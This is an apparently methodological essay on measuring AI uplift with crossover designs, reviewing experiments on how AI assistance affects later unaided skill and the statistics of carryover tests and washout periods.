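Most adults already know fractions, but novices in an uplift study usually face a task they have never done. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested that situation with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks, and a randomly chosen half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The standardised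 difference was −0.74 (p = 0.01), and with 26 people in each group, its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −1.3 to −0.2.

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the control group about 25, a difference that chance could explain, but AI access had a large effect on what people learned. This illustrates the problem with Willan and Pater's argument that a treatment with no effect should leave no carryover.

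Missed practice is the most likely explanation. Programmers without the AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and the gap in quiz scores was largest on the debugging questions. Tracing a network fault resembles debugging, so the forty novices might miss out on learning in the same way. They might not lose as much, though, because Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested concepts and deliberately left out code-writing questions, whereas a crossover would compare people on the task itself.

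Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns. In three of them, people asked conceptual questions, requested explanations along with code, or generated code and then asked about it. The twelve people in these patterns averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the control group. Another twelve had the AI write or debug the code for them and averaged about 33 percent. Each pattern has only two to seven people, and they chose their own way of working, so the difference only hints at the mechanism.

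In their first pilot, 35 percent of participants in the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about 25 percent did so in the second, even after a warning. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. In a crossover, people who use AI in the unaided session raise the unaided average and lower the estimated uplift. Participants who have just seen how quickly the AI works may be especially tempted to do this.

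*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known example of a learning loss, from a randomised trial in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey. According to the summary in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), about 1,000 pupils practised either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Access improved practice scores by 48 percent, but the pupils who had it scored 17 percent lower than the control group on a later exam without AI.

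Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutor version, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) says the tutor largely mitigated the harm, while Liu and colleagues say it did so partially. Either way, much of the harm seems to depend on what kind of help the AI gives.

GPT-4, from 2023, is several generations old. A newer model makes fewer mistakes and explains better, which should help people learn, but it can also do more of the work for them, so the trial's result is a poor guide to the size of the loss today. Liu and colleagues' results depend less on the model's ability because they supplied the solutions.

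### Experiments that find gains

In other recent experiments, people who had used AI later did better without it than people who had not used it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed some students to use AI, while the rest could use a search engine and other ordinary sources. Everyone then took a test without help. Students allowed to use AI, whether or not they did, scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group's 56.3 percent, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead.

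Some of the immediate gain may come from cheating. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the test rules, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so it is hard to attribute the whole result to cheating. However, the later gain is less certain statistically (p = 0.068).

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the problem without AI. Among less-educated participants, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher. Among more-educated participants the gain was 0.07, which chance could explain. These gains are small compared with those on the task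 itself, where AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations for less-educated participants and 0.83 for more-educated ones.

Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did equally well on the main task whether they spent a long or a short time on it, but those who took longer scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher on the follow-up questions. This is another comparison between people who chose how to work, but it fits the idea that people learn from the AI's answer when they read it carefully.

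Other experiments detect little lasting effect in either direction. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI users finished an assisted round of a game with 27.3 of 64 discs, compared with 21.5 for people without AI, but had no reliable advantage in later unaided rounds. *Epistemic Transfer* cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues that found immediate benefits from AI but detected neither a loss of skill nor any learning.

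Among the AI users in the disc game, assisted and unaided scores had a correlation of −0.31, perhaps because the people who let the AI play for them learned least. If ρ were −0.3 for the forty novices, the crossover's standard error would be 5.1 points, compared with 3.2 at a ρ of 0.5. The study would then be about as precise as a parallel-group trial of 62 people, rather than one of 160.

### What separates the gains from the losses?

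Most of these researchers favour an explanation based on how people use the AI. Contractor and Reyes classified only 9 percent of AI users as having the AI do the work for them, and 61 percent as working with it, mostly by asking for explanations. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group mainly wanted answers. The tasks encouraged this difference, because a fraction problem has one short answer to copy, while a student who must pass a test on gene editing has a reason to ask how it works.

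Researchers can influence this too. *Beyond Access* (Amanlou, Amou-Jafari et al., 2026) compared statistics students who were trained to use a language model as a tutor with students who used it freely. The trained students' chats followed an average of 3.2 of six rules for learning with the model, such as asking for the reasoning rather than just the answer, versus 2.4 for the other students. It is less clear whether the training improved later quiz scores, because the study was small and the researchers regrouped students by their behavior before comparing scores. Still, a sentence in the instructions telling participants to work quickly or to learn the material could change λ_A.

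What people appear to carry out of a session depends as much on the test as on the session itself. Cruces and colleagues asked about the same problem that participants had just solved. They avoid calling their result learning because a participant could simply repeat the AI's diagnosis from memory. Contractor and Reyes used new questions on the same topic. Liu and colleagues tested a procedure, which people have to carry out again each time. People can retain facts that the AI gave them more easily than a skill that it used for them.

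Results also depend on what the comparison group does. In the fraction experiments, people without AI practised the tested skill and received corrections. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the group without AI spent just over half its time writing, while the AI group shifted some of that time to reading and searching. Purpose-built tutors can outperform even demanding alternatives. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) cites an experiment in which physics undergraduates using an AI tutor designed for their lessons scored higher on an immediate test than peers in an active-learning class.

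How participants were paid may also matter, though none of these researchers tested it. Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes gave lottery tickets for correct answers, and Cruces and colleagues paid according to performance, including on the follow-up questions. If much of the loss comes from people not making an effort, rewarding performance should reduce it.

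Contractor and Reyes pooled the results of 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29. Results vary widely around that average, because the literature includes many tutors and restricted chatbots that teach better than a general-purpose one. An uplift study with novices, an unfamiliar technical subject and payment for results more closely resembles the experiments that find gains, but if its AI can complete the whole task, it begins to resemble those that find losses. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, since people no longer need to think about what to ask.

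### The effects on the novices' scale

The novices' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, so multiplying each standardised effect by 20 gives its rough size in points for the forty-person example.

| Experiment | Later unaided test | Effect in standard deviations | Points for the novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first | fraction problems | −0.45 | −9 |
| Liu and colleagues, second | fraction problems | −0.20 | −4 |
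| Liu and colleagues, third | reading questions | −0.42 | −8 |
| Shen and Tamkin | quiz on the library | −0.74 | −15 |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated | questions about the same problem | +0.17 | +3 |
| Cruces and colleagues, more educated | questions about the same problem | +0.07 | +1 |
| Contractor and Reyes | test on the same topic | +0.28 | +6 |

The 17 percent loss that Bastani and colleagues found would be about 7 points for novices who average 40 without AI. The conversion probably understates the losses that Liu and colleagues found, because a score based on three problems is very noisy, which increases the standard deviation and so shrinks d. The raw gaps were 17, 6 and 13 points out of 100.

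If these figures were the differential carryover, each would bias the crossover estimate by half its size. With a true uplift of 15 points, the losses Liu and colleagues reported would give estimates between 17 and 19.5, and the gain Contractor and Reyes reported would give about 12. Errors of that size are tolerable in a study of forty people but not in one of four hundred.

### The comparison that a crossover needs

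These figures don't exactly measure the differential carryover, because the experiments compare people who used AI and then worked unaided with people who worked unaided both times. In a crossover, the group that works unaided first uses the AI in its second session.

Let κ (kappa) be what an unaided session adds to a person's next unaided score. The learning experiments measure λ_A − κ, while the bias in a crossover depends on λ_A − λ_U. The two are related as follows:

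λ_A − λ_U = (λ_A − κ) + (κ − λ_U)

The last bracket is the extra benefit of practice to someone who must work alone again, compared with someone who is about to get an AI. It can reverse the sign of the differential carryover. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, λ_A − κ is about −4 points. If unaided practice adds 8 points to later unaided work but only 2 to later work with AI, then λ_A is 4, the differential carryover is +2, and the crossover estimate is 14. The crossover then slightly understates the uplift, even though the learning experiment found a loss. If practice instead adds 2 points to unaided work and 8 to work with AI, λ_A is −2, the differential carryover is −10, and the estimate is 20.

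The analysis so far takes the uplift for newcomers as the target. Researchers might instead want the average of two uplifts, one for newcomers and one for people who have already practised alone. The effect of practice on uplift is then part of what they want to measure, and λ_U drops out of the bias. The crossover estimate is too high by (κ − λ_A)/2, which is 2 points in both versions of the example. The learning experiments measure κ − λ_A, the difference needed to calculate this bias.

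Studies of newcomers have to account for λ_U, but the evidence about it is thin and indirect. Cruces and colleagues found that more-educated participants outscored less-educated ones by 0.55 standard deviations without AI, but by only 0.14 with it, so what people brought to the task mattered about a quarter as much when they had help. If an hour of practice behaves like years of education, which is a big assumption, a benefit of 8 points in unaided work would shrink to 2 points with AI.

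*Borrowed or kept?* suggests the opposite, that unaided work can make people much better at using an AI. One group had to produce its own reasoning before using the AI, while another adopted the AI's output directly. On the AI-assisted task, the group that reasoned first scored 0.75 standard deviations higher for quality of reasoning, which would be 15 points for the novices. But that group did its unaided work on the same task, not in an earlier session on a different one, and it also spent longer and reported more effort. To measure λ_U directly, researchers would randomly assign people either to practise alone or to do something unrelated, and then give everyone the AI for a new task.

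## Can a study's own data show whether carryover occurred?

Other experiments give only a rough idea of the differential carryover in a new study, so researchers often look for it in their own data. Many textbooks have recommended a procedure built on a standard test for it. In a small study, the test rarely detects carryover large enough to matter, and following the procedure can make the results less trustworthy than not testing at all.

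### Comparing the totals

The analyst adds up each person's two scores and compares the average total in the two sequences. Everyone has worked once with AI and once without it, so the uplift and the period effects add the same amount to every total. If the two groups are equally able, only carryover can make their average totals differ, and the difference estimates λ_A − λ_U. In the earlier example where people learned from the AI, the totals were 103 and 97, and the difference of 6 equals the true differential carryover.

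The weakness comes from the adding. A crossover is precise because subtracting one score from the other cancels a person's general ability, whereas adding them counts that ability twice. Each total has a variance of σ² + σ² + 2ρσ², or 2σ²(1 + ρ). Each group's average comes from N/2 people, and the variances of the two averages add:

Standard error of the estimated differential carryover: σ√(8(1 + ρ)/N)

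For the forty novices this is 11 points, compared with 3.2 for the crossover estimate of uplift. A test at the 5 percent level would detect the 6-point differential carryover about 8.5 percent of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent when there is no differential carryover. The table shows how slowly the detection rate rises with more people.

| People | Standard error | Chance of detecting 6 points | Gap detected 80 percent of the time |
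|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 17.9 | 6% | 50 |
| 21 | 15.1 | 7% | 42 |
| 40 | 11.0 | 8.5% | 31 |
| 400 | 3.5 | 41% | 10 |
| 1,050 | 2.1 | 80% | 6 |

With forty people, the test is likely to detect differential carryover only if it reaches 31 points. The bias is half the differential carryover, so carryover of that size would shift the crossover estimate by more than 15 points and could cancel the whole uplift.

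A higher ρ makes the crossover's estimate more precise but the carryover test less powerful. At a ρ of 0.8, the crossover's standard error falls to 2 points and the test's rises to 12. Adjusting the totals for an unaided pretest helps the test a little. At a ρ of 0.5, the adjustment cuts the test's standard error to 8.9 points and raises the chance of detecting the 6-point gap to about 10 percent.

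Liu and Zhang prove more generally that the carryover test has less power than a test of the treatment effect using only the first session, if scores in the two sessions are positively correlated and the differential carryover is no larger than the treatment effect. So a study large enough to check for carryover doesn't need the second session to detect the treatment effect. For the novices, a first-session comparison with about 56 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 15-point uplift. Detecting the 6-point carryover would take roughly 19 times as many people.

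Their second condition is reasonable for surveys, where carryover is usually a weak version of the treatment effect. It is less safe for AI assistance, which can change what people learn without changing how well they perform at the time, as happened with the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study. A very large carryover would be easier to detect, but the test would still miss moderate carryover that is large enough to matter.

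### Grizzle's two-stage procedure

In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed using the test to choose the analysis. The researcher first compares the totals. If the difference isn't significant, they report the crossover estimate. If it is, they discard the second session and report the first-period comparison. Koner explains that Grizzle recommended running the test at the 10 percent level because he knew it had little power. For the forty novices, the higher threshold raises the chance of detecting the 6-point carryover from 8.5 to about 15 percent.

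The procedure sounds prudent and became routine. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, recalls that when he joined a drug company in 1987, its programmers had already written software that ran the test, chose the analysis and returned a p-value.

Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that the procedure produces too many false positives even without carryover, and more with it. The carryover test and the first-period comparison both use the first session's scores, so their errors tend to coincide. *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial* (Kabaila and Giri, 2008) gives the correlation between the two estimates as √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.87 for the novices.

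Suppose AI gives the novices no uplift and nothing carries over. The totals can then differ only because chance put abler people in one group. This doesn't affect the crossover estimate, which compares each person with themselves, but it shifts the first-period estimate, which always equals the crossover estimate plus half the difference in totals. With forty people, the carryover test is significant at the 10 percent level when the totals differ by more than about 18 points, which puts the first-period estimate at least 9 points away from the crossover estimate. A first-period estimate only about 12 points from zero would look like a significant uplift or harm.

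About 37 percent of the first-period comparisons that follow a significant carryover test would therefore be false positives. Across all studies, including those that keep the crossover estimate, the false positive rate would be about 8 percent instead of 5. The researcher abandons the crossover estimate, which isn't affected by chance differences between the groups, when those differences are largest.

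Senn simulated 1,000 trials of 24 people each, with no treatment effect, no carryover and a ρ of 0.7. The crossover analysis alone gave 50 false positives and the first-period comparison alone gave 53, both close to the 50 that a 5 percent test should give. The two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 of the trials, and in 48 of those the first-period comparison was significant too.

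For the novices, the two-stage procedure adds some false positives without protecting against real carryover. With the 6-point differential carryover and a true uplift of 15, its 95 percent interval would contain the true uplift about 83 percent of the time. That figure would be 84 percent if the study always reported the crossover estimate, and the intended 95 percent if it always used only the first session.

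Increasing the sample size can make the procedure less reliable before it makes it more reliable. Liu and Zhang simulated the procedure using the variances from the "welfare" survey and found that its intervals contained the true effect 92.4 percent of the time with no differential carryover, but only 43.3 percent of the time when differential carryover was 0.19 points on the three-point scale. In another simulation, which held differential carryover fixed and increased the sample, coverage fell to about 37 percent and then rose back to 95 percent. Coverage recovered because the test detected the carryover almost every time in large samples, so the researcher almost always discarded the second session.

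### Attempts to repair it

Koner describes a correction to the two-stage analysis that Senn proposed in 1996 for people who, in the words of his title, "can't be persuaded" to abandon that analysis. The researcher multiplies the significance levels of the carryover and treatment tests and uses the product as the threshold for the first-period comparison. With levels of 10 and 5 percent, the threshold is 0.5 percent. This keeps false positives below 5 percent, but a study of forty novices would meet that threshold in the first session only about 29 percent of the time, even with a true uplift of 15 points.

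Freeman preferred a Bayesian analysis by Andy Grieve, which combines the data with prior beliefs about carryover. Grieve later wrote, in a comment on Senn's post, that his method had a major flaw because it treated carryover and the treatment effect as unrelated, when carryover is very unlikely to be larger than the treatment effect. That criticism makes sense for drugs, but the relationship is harder to specify for AI. An explanation from an AI can raise scores on both the current task and the next one, while a copied answer may raise the current score and lower the next.

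Kabaila and Giri instead built a single confidence interval whose centre and width change smoothly with the estimated carryover. They designed it to contain the true effect 95 percent of the time, whatever the carryover. In their example, ρ is 0.5, the same as for the novices. When nothing carries over, the interval is on average about 8 percent shorter than the one from the first session alone, and at worst it is 6 percent longer. The ordinary crossover interval is half as long as the first-session interval, so nearly all of the crossover's advantage comes from assuming that differential carryover is absent.

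They also compared the crossover with a parallel-group trial that collects the same number of scores, such as 80 people measured once instead of 40 measured twice. If the researcher uses an interval of this kind and limits how much longer it can become, the parallel-group trial gives the shorter interval for any ρ up to about 0.92. This large-sample result is a strong argument for the parallel-group trial if a team can find 80 suitable novices, but it doesn't help a team that can find only 40, because it counts scores rather than people.

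Senn says nobody should use the two-stage procedure. He is less certain about the carryover test itself, since more evidence ought to be better than less, but he has no good advice on what to do after a significant result. In *The controversy over the AB/BA design*, he compares the test to screening for a disease, which doctors should not assume is beneficial until they know how often it misses cases and raises false alarms. He concludes that an adequate washout is the only defence against carryover.

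### What to report instead

A non-significant carryover test is compatible with a large carryover, so it can't justify using the crossover estimate. An interval makes this plain in a way that a p-value doesn't. If the forty novices produced the averages in the example, the researcher could report:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift, first session only | 15 | 2 to 28 |
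| Uplift, crossover | 12 | 6 to 18 |
| Differential carryover | 6 | −16 to 28 |

The carryover test for these data would give a p-value of about 0.6, but it would be careless to report this as "no evidence of carryover" when the crossover estimate could be too high by up to 8 points or too low by up to 14. These limits come from halving the ends of the carryover interval, which assumes that the uplift is the same in both sessions. If a score ceiling made the uplift differ between sessions, it would change the totals in the same way as carryover.

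The researchers should choose the main estimate before seeing the data, then show how it would change under different assumptions, a kind of sensitivity analysis that Liu and Zhang recommend. If the differential carryover were known, adding half of it to the crossover estimate would give the corrected uplift, with the same standard error. If the researchers judge from earlier learning experiments that it lies between −9 and +6 points, the corrected estimate would lie between 7.5 and 15 points, and the intervals around those values would together run from about 1 to 21. The researchers could still conclude that AI helps, but with far less precision than the crossover's own interval suggests.

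Here, the result would become non-significant if the unaided session produced at least about 12 points more carryover than the aided session. Liu and Zhang also ask researchers to report this minimum gap, which helps show that there is some uplift. To show that uplift is small, a study needs the upper end of the range instead.

They suggest using the crossover estimate when it is robust to plausible carryover and otherwise reporting the first-period estimate. This advice calls for more caution, because researchers who decide which applies after seeing the results are again choosing the estimate based on the data, which was the problem with Grizzle's procedure.

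### What researchers do in practice

Most crossover studies are too small for a carryover test to be useful, and most don't report one. *Design, analysis, and presentation of crossover trials*, by Mills, Chan and colleagues, reviewed 127 clinical crossovers published in December 2000. The median trial had 15 people. Only 17 percent described or used a carryover test, and 29 percent addressed carryover in their methods. Of the 83 glaucoma trials that Li and colleagues examined, 10 percent mentioned a test and 19 percent gave first-period results separately. Omitting the test is defensible, but readers can't check for carryover themselves without the first-period results.

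Software engineering is closer to AI assistance, because its experiments usually give people a tool or method and measure their performance. In 2015 Sira Vegas and two colleagues published guidelines for crossovers in that field, after finding that none of 38 earlier studies had dealt with carryover in the analysis. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 experiments whose reports cited the guidelines. The median experiment had 21 participants. Two of the 67 included carryover in their statistical model, 6 tested for it separately and 17 acknowledged it as a limitation. The other 42 either ignored it or assumed that the design had dealt with it. The field as a whole probably does worse, since these researchers had at least cited the guidelines.

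The 3 percent figure is less damning than it looks, because no model can estimate separate sequence and carryover effects in a two-sequence crossover. The guidelines recommend a mixed model, a regression that gives each person their own baseline, with terms for treatment, period, sequence and carryover. But with only two sequences, a chance difference between the groups would explain the four averages as well as carryover does. For the novices, a model with a sequence term would give an uplift of 12, and one with a carryover term would give 15. Frattini and colleagues note that the original guidelines allowed a study to simply acknowledge carryover if it could not separate it from other effects. The 42 experiments without even that acknowledgement are more concerning.

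More than 30 years after Freeman's paper, some clinical researchers still use the two-stage procedure, as Senn (2022) complains in *Viewpoint*. One example is *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, which reports a trial of a dementia drug. The researchers ran two carryover tests for each outcome before judging whether the drug worked, and their rule was to use only the first period if either test was significant. *Clinical trial of insulin-like growth factor-1 in Phelan-McDermid syndrome* describes a test of the totals in ten patients, run to check that the washout had worked. If their scores were as variable as the novices', the test would have had a good chance of detecting a gap only if it was about three standard deviations or larger.

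One of the two tests in the dementia trial takes a better approach because it uses measurements taken just before each period. An AI study could give everyone a short unaided test before each session and compare how much the two groups improved. Subtracting each person's first score from their second removes differences in general ability. If the short tests were as reliable as the main task, the standard error for forty novices would be 6.3 points instead of 11. The comparison would still detect a 6-point difference only about 16 percent of the time. It also measures only what each session adds to unaided work, so it would miss any effect of unaided practice on later work with AI.

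In the 2019 CONSORT extension for crossover trials, Dwan and colleagues ask researchers to explain why they chose a crossover, justify the assumption that carryover is negligible, and discuss carryover among the limitations. They don't recommend testing for it. They do recommend reporting results for each treatment in each period and, ideally, the correlation between a person's two scores, which would let readers calculate all three rows of the table above. The EQUATOR Network, which collects reporting guidelines, lists the extension in its *Blog Archives* alongside a 2025 extension for trials in which whole groups switch treatments.

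Dwan and colleagues doubt that many researchers will report carryover as a limitation, because it could invalidate their trial. As an example of a well-justified washout period, they quote a drug trial that used two weeks, at least five times the half-life of either drug. AI studies have no comparable figure for how long people remember an explanation.

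## Can a washout period remove knowledge?

Drug researchers can usually calculate how long to wait between treatments, because the body clears a drug at a rate they can measure. What people learn from an AI system may not fade at any fixed rate. Waiting weakens some kinds of carryover, especially memory for particular answers, but it is much less likely to remove a method that someone has understood. A novice may well learn such a method while working with a good AI system.

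### How long to wait for a drug

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to clear half of it. If the half-life is h, the share left after time t is:

Share remaining = (1/2)^(t/h)

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends waiting at least five half-lives between treatments in crossover studies that compare two versions of the same drug, such as a generic tablet and the original (*M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms*, 2024). After five half-lives, about 3 percent of the drug is left. With a half-life of eight hours, that takes 40 hours. If the wait would be impractically long, the FDA accepts a parallel-group trial instead.

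Researchers can check whether the washout worked by measuring the drug in each person's blood just before the second period. If the level is above 5 percent of the person's peak in that period, the FDA advises leaving that person's second period out of the main analysis. The FDA doesn't consider the statistical test of carryover useful, and tells researchers not to switch to the first-period comparison because of its result. That seems right, because a blood sample measures leftover drug directly, while the test compares totals and can barely detect carryover.

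### Why knowledge has no half-life

How much someone forgets during a washout period depends on the person, how well they understood the material and whether they use it before the next session. Someone who learns to test a network one link at a time may try it on their own router that weekend, and know the method better at the second session than at the end of the first.

Memory also seems to fade quickly at first and then much more slowly. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) cites studies of non-medical pictures in which recognition fell sharply during the first month, although people who still remembered a picture after a month might remember it a year later. Waiting five half-lives works for a drug because each half-life removes the same share of what is left, but memory does not seem to fade at a constant rate like this.

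A person who appears to have forgotten something may still benefit from having learned it. In an 1885 book, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described relearning lists of nonsense syllables in less time than he had first needed to memorise them. A novice who can't describe a method at the start of the second session may pick it up again after a few minutes of working on a similar fault. A quick test before the session could therefore miss carryover that appears during it.

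Such a test has other disadvantages compared with a blood sample. In the example of the forty novices, each person's score varies by about 14 points between sessions for reasons unrelated to their general ability, so a 6-point effect of retained knowledge could not be detected in any one person. Taking the test may also remind people of what they learned.

Memory of a particular fault often weakens within weeks, and researchers can also deal with it by changing the task. But a method for finding faults is a general skill that people can use on new tasks and may keep for years.

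### Doctors who read the same images twice

Washout periods have worked best in medical imaging. In a reader study, radiologists interpret the same images under two conditions, for example once with AI software that marks suspicious areas and once without it. Using the same images keeps the difficulty constant, but a radiologist who remembers a tumour from the first reading can find it again without the AI.

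Haygood and colleagues examined 110 published imaging experiments and judged that memory could have affected 68 of them. Among the 52 that reported whether they used a gap, the median was 14 days and the most common choice was 7 days. Six had no gap. They recommend a gap of seven weeks when feasible, but only 7 of the 52 experiments waited that long.

The gaps in studies of AI assistance vary just as much. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, most studies left a gap of between one week and six months. Four had no gap because readers gave an answer, saw the AI's output and then revised their answer. Four others reported no precaution against readers remembering cases. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a gap of at least a month as common in radiology. Pathologists who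 compare glass slides with digital scans wait from a few days to many months, according to *Validation of digital microscopy*.

A long gap doesn't make up for a fixed order. *Bringing light to the reading room* describes four neuroradiologists who looked for bleeding in brain scans in a brightly lit room and then, more than six months later, in a normal dim one. By then they had probably forgotten the scans. But because the bright room came first, the study could not separate the effect of the lighting from the effect of anything else that changed between the two readings.

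The FDA has separate guidance for software that points out possible abnormalities in medical images. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), it asks manufacturers to use well-controlled designs that prevent or limit bias, especially when doctors read the images in a laboratory rather than a clinic.

Researchers have also tested whether readers remember images. In the experiments that Haygood and colleagues review, readers who had seen 20 to 40 images recognised them slightly more often than chance after gaps of a few minutes to a few days. In a study of PET/CT, a type of scan used to find cancer, memory biased the results after a gap of two days. After 50 days, readers had no conscious memory of the images. The recommendation of seven weeks appears to rest mainly on the 50-day result, which is little evidence for a general rule.

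A newer experiment gives a better idea of what readers remember after a short gap. Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026), in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, asked 33 radiologists to interpret ten chest X-rays each, without telling them a memory test would follow. After a median of 35 hours, the radiologists saw six of the same patients again, mixed with six new ones. They said they remembered 50 percent of the repeated patients, but also 20 percent of the new ones.

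The repeated patients appeared in follow-up X-rays rather than the original ones, so identical images might have been easier to recognise. Still, the radiologists' memories were vague, and they correctly recalled a patient's made-up name or place in the first session in only 5 of 396 examinations. Fink and colleagues did not ask whether the radiologists remembered their diagnoses, which is what would matter in a reader study. But someone who is unsure whether they have seen a patient before probably doesn't remember much about the X-ray.

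A washout period of several weeks seems adequate for a typical reader study. Even two weeks probably leaves only a small bias if each radiologist reads dozens of similar images in a random order.

### Why novices are different

An experienced radiologist has already seen thousands of images, so reading another forty hardly changes their skill. They might carry over mostly memories of individual images, and forty chest X-rays are easy to mix up. A novice in an uplift study is quickly improving at the skill the study measures, and may do only one or two tasks, which are much easier to remember.

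The kind of help also differs, since detection software marks an area of an image, whereas a chatbot can explain how to do the whole task. Two months after getting a chatbot's help, a novice may have forgotten which cable was faulty but still know to check the cables first.

The memory experiments could not have detected this kind of carryover even in radiologists, because they tested only whether readers remembered seeing an image or patient before. A radiologist might learn from the software to look more carefully at a region where they often miss things, and keep doing so after forgetting every image in the study. We can infer little from the 50-day result about how long a novice remembers a procedure.

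### What people still know a week later

Experiments on learning with AI have begun to include delayed tests, which show more directly how quickly the effect of an AI session fades. Contractor and Reyes tested their 211 students without AI immediately after the study session and again about a week later, when 204 returned.

In the July 2026 version of the paper, the immediate gain from AI access was 6.7 percentage points (7.2 in another version). A week later it was 5.1 points (p = 0.027), about 76 percent of the immediate gain. Both estimates are imprecise, and the drop could easily be due to chance. The gain was 0.27 standard deviations both times. The second test had ten questions instead of five, which probably made scores less spread out, so a smaller gain in points was equally large in standard deviations.

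The control group's scores suggest a similar rate of forgetting. These students averaged 30.6 percent before studying, 56.3 percent immediately afterwards and 49.5 percent a week later, so they kept roughly three-quarters of what they had learned. Each test used different questions, so a change in difficulty could explain part of the drop.

The two groups' essays differed little in quality while one group had access to AI. A week later, everyone wrote another essay on the same subject without help, and the students who had previously had AI access scored 0.30 standard deviations higher for style and clarity and 0.26 higher for relevance. The difference in overall quality was 0.20 standard deviations and could be due to chance. Contractor and Reyes compared several aspects of quality, so the two clearer results deserve some caution, but there is no sign that the effect of the AI session had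 washed out.

How long the effect lasts may depend on how people used the AI. The July version classifies 32 percent of AI users as having the AI do the work for them (9 percent in the other version) and 49 percent as working with it. Among those who had it do the work, the gain in essay quality fell from 0.54 standard deviations to 0.02 when they wrote alone. The AI had written much of their first essay, so this drop isn't really forgetting. Their gain on the knowledge test fell from 0.33 to 0.19, while for those who worked with the AI it fell from 0.44 to 0.29. Students chose how to use the AI and the groups are small, so these rates of decline are rough.

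Contractor and Reyes found only two other studies that measured retention, and both reported gains of 0.41 standard deviations. One tested how well people wrote cover letters after 24 hours, and the other tested how well they modified code after a week. Both tests required people to do something rather than recall facts, which makes them closer to an uplift study.

If the novices' 6-point differential carryover also shrank to 76 percent of its original size in a week, the error in the crossover estimate would fall from 3 points to 2.3, a small improvement for a study with a standard error of 3.2. The carryover left after later weeks depends on the kind of knowledge involved. The table compares two cases. In the first, the carryover keeps shrinking by the same proportion every week. In the second, half of it comes from a method that people never forget, and the other half fades fast enough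 to give the same total after one week.

| Gap between sessions | Error if everything fades | Error if half never fades |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 points | 3.0 points |
| 1 week | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 weeks | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 7 weeks | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 13 weeks | 0.1 | 1.5 |

A test after one week cannot show whether all of the carryover will fade or some of it is permanent. If all of it fades at a constant rate, its half-life is about two and a half weeks, and a washout of five half-lives would take nearly 13 weeks. If half of it is permanent, no washout period is long enough to remove it.

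A much larger trial found a smaller difference after a week. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. A random half had an AI tutor during one class of online maths practice. The tutor guided them through their mistakes and avoided giving direct answers. The other pupils used the same platform without the tutor. Separately, a random half of all pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

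About a week later, the pupils took a test with two questions on topics they had practised and two on topics they had not. Among pupils under the three-in-a-row rule, 40.2 percent of those with the tutor correctly answered the practised question from the first exercise, compared with 37.0 percent of those without it (p = 0.065). The two groups did almost equally well on the matching unpractised question. The gain on the practised question is equivalent to little more than 1 point on the novices' scale. Without the rule, the tutor had almost no effect on the delayed test.

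These results do not show how much the pupils forgot, because the earlier measurements were taken during practice, when one group still had the tutor. After a mistake, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next attempt right. Among pupils without the tutor, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share who managed three correct answers in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, but it had no detectable effect a week later. Oreopoulos and colleagues cannot tell whether pupils forgot what they had learned or had never understood much.

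The small difference is encouraging for crossovers, but both groups watched teaching videos and saw worked solutions. In an uplift study, people usually learn much less in the session without AI, so the difference in what they retain from each session could be larger.

### What a longer gap costs

Waiting can make the bias worse if some kinds of carryover fade faster than others. Suppose the novices learn enough in an AI session to add 8 points to their next unaided score, but also become less willing to make an effort, which lowers that score by 6. An unaided session adds 2 points to their next score with AI. If the second session starts immediately, both carryovers are 2 points and the crossover estimate is correct. If the second session is held the next day, and the novices' effort has recovered but their knowledge remains, the carryovers are 8 and 2, and the estimate is 3 points too low.

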